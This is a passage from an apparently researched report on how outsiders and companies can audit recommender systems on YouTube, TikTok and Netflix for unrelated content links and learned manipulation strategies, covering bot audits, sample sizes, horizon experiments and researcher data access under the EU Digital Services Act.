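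Paired accounts differ in a single behaviour, so a difference in their recommendations should come from that behaviour. In 2023, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, set up two YouTube accounts posing as nine-year-old boys who liked video games. One account clicked on YouTube's recommendations and the other ignored them. Over a month, YouTube recommended 382 gun videos to the account that clicked and 34 to the account that didn't. The gap is large, but it comes from only one pair, and two accounts with identical behaviour can also receive different feeds. A stronger test would run several copies of each account and check whether recommendations differ more between the two behaviours than among copies of the same account.

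Counterfactual bots combine real histories with scripted behaviour. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Four accounts each watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations: one took the top suggestion beside each video, one took a random suggestion from that list, and one took a random video from the homepage. This let the researchers compare what the person watched with what the system would have supplied. The same design could be used to study a link between unrelated content by counting how often each account reaches the rain recording.

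Volunteers can also donate their data. European law entitles people to a copy of what a platform holds about them, and projects such as The Markup's Citizen Browser have collected recommendations directly from users. Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's data packages contain lists of links with dates but not the videos themselves, so the lists become useless once the links expire.

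Donated data is also too sparse to test most single links. In the earlier lift example, 120 people in a million used both items, six times as many as chance predicts. A random sample of 1,000 donors would probably include none of them, and it would take about 83,000 donors to expect ten. Donations are therefore better for testing whether a pattern holds across thousands of similar videos.

### How many accounts an audit needs

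Suppose relaxation videos make up 1% of recommendations for ordinary accounts, and an investigator suspects that they make up 4% for accounts that watch sourdough videos. This formula gives the number of independent recommendations needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Each group needs about 424 recommendations.

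Recommendations to the same account are correlated because they depend on the same history. If each account supplies m recommendations with correlation r, the investigator must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 recommendations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,230 recommendations from 62 accounts. The table shows the number of accounts per group in other cases.

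| Recommendations per account | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 62 | 143 |
| 200 | 3 | 45 | 129 |

Recording ten times as much from each account does little to reduce the number of accounts an audit needs. With a correlation of 0.1, an audit needs at least 43 accounts per group no matter how long it runs.

Labelling errors further increase the number of recommendations needed. In Pecher and colleagues' checks, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly for 95% to 98% of videos, and its mistakes were all false positives. If the software wrongly labelled 2% of other videos as relaxation, the measured shares would be about 3% and 6% instead of 1% and 4%. The investigator would then need about 770 independent recommendations per group instead of 424. For a rare category, people should check every video that the software labels as a match.

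### What the older YouTube audits found

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, screened 1,187 studies and kept 23 that tested whether YouTube's recommendations led to problematic material, such as extremism, conspiracy theories or videos unsafe for children. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results, and two did not implicate it.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the review's definition, a recommendation from one conspiracy video to another was enough to implicate the system, although any similarity-based recommender would make such recommendations. Only four of the studies accounted for personalisation. The review also assumed that all the studies were equally good, and its searches ended in December 2020.

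One of the studies did find an unrelated link, when a program that followed recommendations got from videos about martial arts and tiny houses to conspiracy videos. This shows that a route existed, but not how many people took it. Much of this work is now hard to repeat because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made many of these studies possible.

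Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in early 2023 using counterfactual bots. They studied 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the accounts that followed only recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the accounts that copied real people. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, so YouTube was recommending more moderate videos to those viewers than they chose.

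In another experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to watching videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the suggestions beside the video after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

### The argument that users want this material

These results support a demand-side explanation, in which people look for certain material and the recommender mostly responds. As further evidence, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies of real browsing in which people did not watch more radical videos as a session went on or as the months passed. How much they watched was closely related to what they read elsewhere on the web, where YouTube's recommender has no influence. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users replaced its conspiracy material with similar material from other sites.

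Bursts of viewing fit the same explanation. People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards, and this seems to reflect a change in what they want rather than an overreaction by the recommender. Accounts that copied such a burst and then followed only recommendations went on to less partisan videos than the real viewers did.

The same reasoning applies to links between unrelated content. If night bakers also like rain sounds, the link between the two comes from their existing tastes. For political videos on YouTube since 2019, the demand-side explanation has better support than the claim that the recommender radicalises ordinary viewers. It also implies that removing the recommendation may not remove the interest.

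The study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is less convincing as an argument against a learned strategy. It measures a person's "preference" as the gap between what the person watched and what the recommendations would have supplied. But the person had been using YouTube for months or years, and if its recommendations had already changed their tastes, their later choices would still count as their own preference. In the 30-step example, seven unrelated items raise the user's click rate on the familiar item from 40% to 75%. If that user later searches for the familiar item, the method attributes the search entirely to the user, even if the unrelated items prompted it.

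The experiment also has narrower limits. It covered only desktop viewing, and it compressed months of activity into two or three days, so it could have missed slow responses by the recommender. Demand from some users can also change what others see, as the 2019 case of YouTube's children's videos suggests.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Pecher and colleagues ran their TikTok audit in September 2025 and January 2026. In one part, they assigned eight accounts to each contested topic and gave them a history on it. The accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking video that came up. The table shows how many videos on its contested topic each group received over 15 days.

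| Subject | Videos received |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking eventually took over the feeds of the first three groups. The accounts' instructions explain much of this. TikTok showed the accounts a few cooking videos, they responded enthusiastically, and TikTok showed them more, as a myopic learner would. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show that there was a hidden reason for showing cooking to people interested in climate change.

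The instructions don't explain why cooking affected the results for vaccines but not for politics. The most popular hashtags for both subjects had roughly 20 to 30 million uses, so popularity alone is a poor explanation. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may treat subjects prone to misinformation differently, in which case the difference would come from a human decision.

Other audits found different political effects. Pecher and colleagues gave four accounts an equal history of left-wing and right-wing videos and found that TikTok favoured videos opposed to the right. They also summarise an audit from the 2024 US election in which TikTok favoured right-leaning videos, even for accounts that started with left-leaning ones. In an audit of X from the same election, new accounts received more right-leaning posts, while established accounts mostly received posts from their own side. In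 a large study of YouTube Shorts, recommendations soon moved from videos on the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election to entertainment.

Some of this disagreement may reflect real changes in the platforms or in the news. Stravato Emes notes that small differences in account settings, session length or starting videos can also lead researchers to different conclusions, and that a finding may be out of date within months. Small samples add to the problem. Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for the result from four accounts. Their test could not have given a value below about 0.03 if each account had counted once, so the calculation must have treated repeated measurements of the same accounts as separate evidence.

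Evidence on Instagram is harder to collect through official channels. Stravato Emes reports that the data feeds platforms offer to researchers omit about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. An investigator who relied on these data feeds could miss the link.

Undisclosed advertising also complicates testing, because an odd recommendation without an advertising label may still be paid for. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) audits advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok. Pecher and colleagues report that their group's earlier audit of commercial content, including undisclosed promotions, found targeting based on minors' interests to be five to eight times stronger than the targeting in formal advertising to adults.

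### Why an audit can show a link but rarely a strategy

A careful audit can establish that a platform recommends rain recordings after sourdough videos more often than after matched videos. To show that this is a learned strategy, the audit would also have to show that the recommendation changes people's tastes and that the system makes it for that reason. Sock-puppet accounts can't show a change in tastes because they have none and only follow instructions. Outsiders also can't see how often real users click on the rain recording or what the system might have shown instead, so they can't tell whether the system is giving up immediate engagement.

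A system pursuing a strategy might show many unrelated items early on, when few people respond to them. Even this behaviour, the most suggestive of a strategy, could be ordinary exploration. Pecher and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the accounts that followed US politics. Relevant videos usually made up 60% to 80% of the feed, but their share fell to about 20% near the end of days 3 and 6. The researchers interpret these bursts of unrelated videos as exploration, and they warn that TikTok may explore more with new accounts. The audit data would look the same if TikTok were showing the unrelated videos to change users' habits.

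Outsiders have a better chance of testing whether a link is a learned strategy when a company announces a change in what its system optimises. Suppose a service switches from clicks to return visits on a known date, and unrelated links of a particular kind soon become more common across thousands of items. That would be evidence that the longer horizon matters, especially if accounts started before and after the change were otherwise treated the same. But companies often release several changes at once, and outsiders may not know about the others.

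### An experiment that varies the horizon

The company could test for a strategy directly by randomly assigning users to recommenders that differ only in their horizon. The short-horizon system would count the immediate response, and the long-horizon system would also count engagement over the following weeks. Both would need the same model, candidate items, business rules and amount of exploration. The experiment has to vary the system because the comparison-policy test relies on users who can be made unable to change, which is possible only in simulation.

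The experiment would have four steps:

1. Before it starts, the company records how often people respond to each type of item and lists the unrelated links it suspects.
2. In the first weeks, it checks whether the long-horizon system shows more unrelated items that few people respond to.
3. It follows both groups for several months and compares their engagement.
4. At the end, it gives everyone the same feed for a week or two and compares what they choose.

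In the 30-step example, the long-horizon system's user has made 0.7 clicks after seven steps, compared with 2.8 for the short-horizon system's user, and the totals don't meet until step 13. Stopping a test in the first week might therefore lead a platform to reject the long-horizon system just before its approach began to work.

Both groups see the same feed at the end because higher engagement alone could come from a system knowing users' existing tastes better. That knowledge gives no advantage when the items are identical. In the example, users of the long-horizon system would click on the familiar item 75% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. The table shows how this comparison separates the main explanations.

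| Explanation | Early unrelated items | Later engagement | Choices on the common feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | More with the long horizon | Higher with the long horizon | Differ between groups |
| Learning existing tastes | More with the long horizon | Higher with the long horizon | Same in both groups |
| Side effect of immediate clicks | Same in both groups | Same in both groups | Same in both groups |

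Users may change even in the last case, but they change equally in both groups.

A third group, given the long-horizon system with the suspected links blocked, would make the result more convincing. If blocking the links removed much of the later gain and the shift in choices, the links would partly explain both. Otherwise, the long-horizon system might be changing users in some other way.

Existing logs are a poor substitute for a live test because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a log collected under one recommender can't readily show what a user's preferences would have become if another had been in use from the start.

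The experiment also raises an ethical problem, since it could expose people to a manipulative system. If the company already uses a long horizon, it can reduce this risk by moving a random group to a shorter one.

### When the groups affect each other

The comparison assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other. This assumption can fail on a social platform because people share videos across groups, and items that become popular in one group appear more popular to everyone. Creators may also start making more of whatever the long-horizon system rewards.

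Shared training data is a less visible problem. Suppose the long-horizon system leads 10% of its users to watch both sourdough and rain, compared with 1% in the short-horizon group. If the groups are equal in size and both systems train on the combined log, the overlap in their training data is 5.5%. Because of this overlap, the short-horizon system starts recommending rain to sourdough viewers too. The groups become more alike, and the company may wrongly conclude that the horizon has no effect.

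Each system should therefore train only on its own group's data, and the groups should be equal in size so that neither system has an advantage. Every component that learns from engagement has to be separated this way, because a shared retrieval model could transfer the link between groups even if the ranking models were separate.

To limit contact between users on different systems, the company could assign whole communities or regions to the same system. According to the multiplier used for sock-puppet accounts, an experiment with 1,000 people per community and a correlation of only 0.01 between them needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. A company could run both designs, since a much larger effect with communities than with individuals would suggest that users were influencing each other.

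### Netflix's long experiment

Netflix has run an experiment with much of the necessary structure. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. In this design, which engineers call a holdback, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got the normal service, including every improvement Netflix released during the test.

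The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles. Recommendations and viewing both shifted away from the biggest hits, mostly toward moderately popular titles. The effects on engagement held steady or grew over the 60 days.

Netflix could measure a 0.21% change in an experiment with 8.5 million people. Measuring an effect a tenth as large with the same relative precision would take 100 times as many people, or about 850 million. A horizon experiment is therefore practical for a strategy that has a noticeable effect on the whole service, but probably not for one link between two obscure videos.

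Netflix also recorded both what it recommended and what people watched, which a test for a strategy would need. The company runs such holdbacks periodically, so it could add a group with a different horizon without needing an entirely new kind of test.

The 2025 experiment can't show whether Netflix's recommender has learned a strategy, because the groups differed in more than horizon. The changes also included new model designs, different weights for actions such as plays and ratings, separate rankers for parts of the interface, and updated training data. Netflix optimises engagement signals chosen as stand-ins for long-term retention, so some changes might have affected the horizon indirectly, but the results can't isolate that effect.

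Aridor and colleagues, six researchers who all worked at Netflix, explain the gains as better matching. In their model, each subscriber has fixed tastes and the improved system finds suitable titles more often. That is plausible, particularly for routine improvements over two months. But because the model assumes fixed tastes, the good fit between its predictions and the results is not evidence that tastes stayed fixed.

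One of their findings also shows why later viewing is a poor measure of changed preferences. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because better recommendations led people to try extra titles. A group can therefore appear to have different tastes only because it watches more. Offering both groups the same items at the end would reduce this problem.

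### What European law lets researchers see

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is outsiders' best route to a company's own experiments. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026. The only Chinese companies Peers names are AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein, so the law probably doesn't cover Kuaishou, whose system for shortening the time between visits is the best candidate for a horizon test.

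The article provides two kinds of access. Under paragraph 12, eligible researchers can get publicly visible platform data. Under paragraph 4, only researchers vetted by a national regulator can get internal data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also study a systemic risk, such as harm to children or to users' mental well-being. A project on an odd link between sourdough and rain would not qualify by itself, but one on whether feeds build late-night habits in teenagers might.

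Access to public data improved in 2026. In December 2025, the Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to its public data, without quota limits, until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). In July, the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and to state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cautions that the details remain unclear.

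These gains help auditors but don't give them access to the company's internal records. They may also leave it unclear whether sock-puppet accounts are allowed, since a personalised feed is visible only to the account that receives it. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that their bots broke TikTok's terms of service but argue that paragraph 12 permits this for research on systemic risks.

In principle, EU law lets vetted researchers request a wide range of internal platform data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples such as individual histories of what users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. A platform can't automatically refuse a request by citing commercial interests, though these may lead to stricter security conditions.

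Training objectives are not on the list, but the regulation presents the listed items as current examples, so a researcher could argue that an objective also counts as data about recommendations. Platforms must also supply documentation for the data they release, including records of changes and descriptions of the system's architecture, which might reveal the horizon. Regulators have a clearer right under Article 40(3), which allows them to make a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

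The regulation only partly covers experiment logs. It lists test results, but these may include only the measures that the company chose. To look for a strategy, researchers would also need to know which version each user received, what it showed them and what they did afterwards. They could request individual histories for this, but they can't require the company to run a new experiment. If a platform has never varied the horizon, it can object that the data doesn't exist.

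Nobody had tested these arguments successfully by September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a 16 September report on a conference talk in Hamburg, says regulators had not approved any. The catalogues in which platforms must describe their internal data were still superficial, so applicants had to guess what to request.

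The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data. The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February. They had failed five of seven requirements, including proof of their status as vetted researchers and of their security arrangements.

Even with approval, researchers would need to check the data, because the platform itself supplies it. At an event in Paris on 17 November, reported in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, the Commission's Victor Alamercery acknowledged that researchers would have to compare the data with other sources. Sock-puppet accounts could provide one such comparison. If the company's records show that a version recommended rain after sourdough in 15% of sessions, test accounts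 on that version should see it at about the same rate.

An investigator with limited time should probably ask for past tests in which one version of the recommender gave later engagement more weight than another version did. The request should cover which users got each version, the items they were shown, the predicted response rates for those items, and several months of the users' later behaviour. If such a test exists, it could answer much of the question without exposing anyone to a new experiment.
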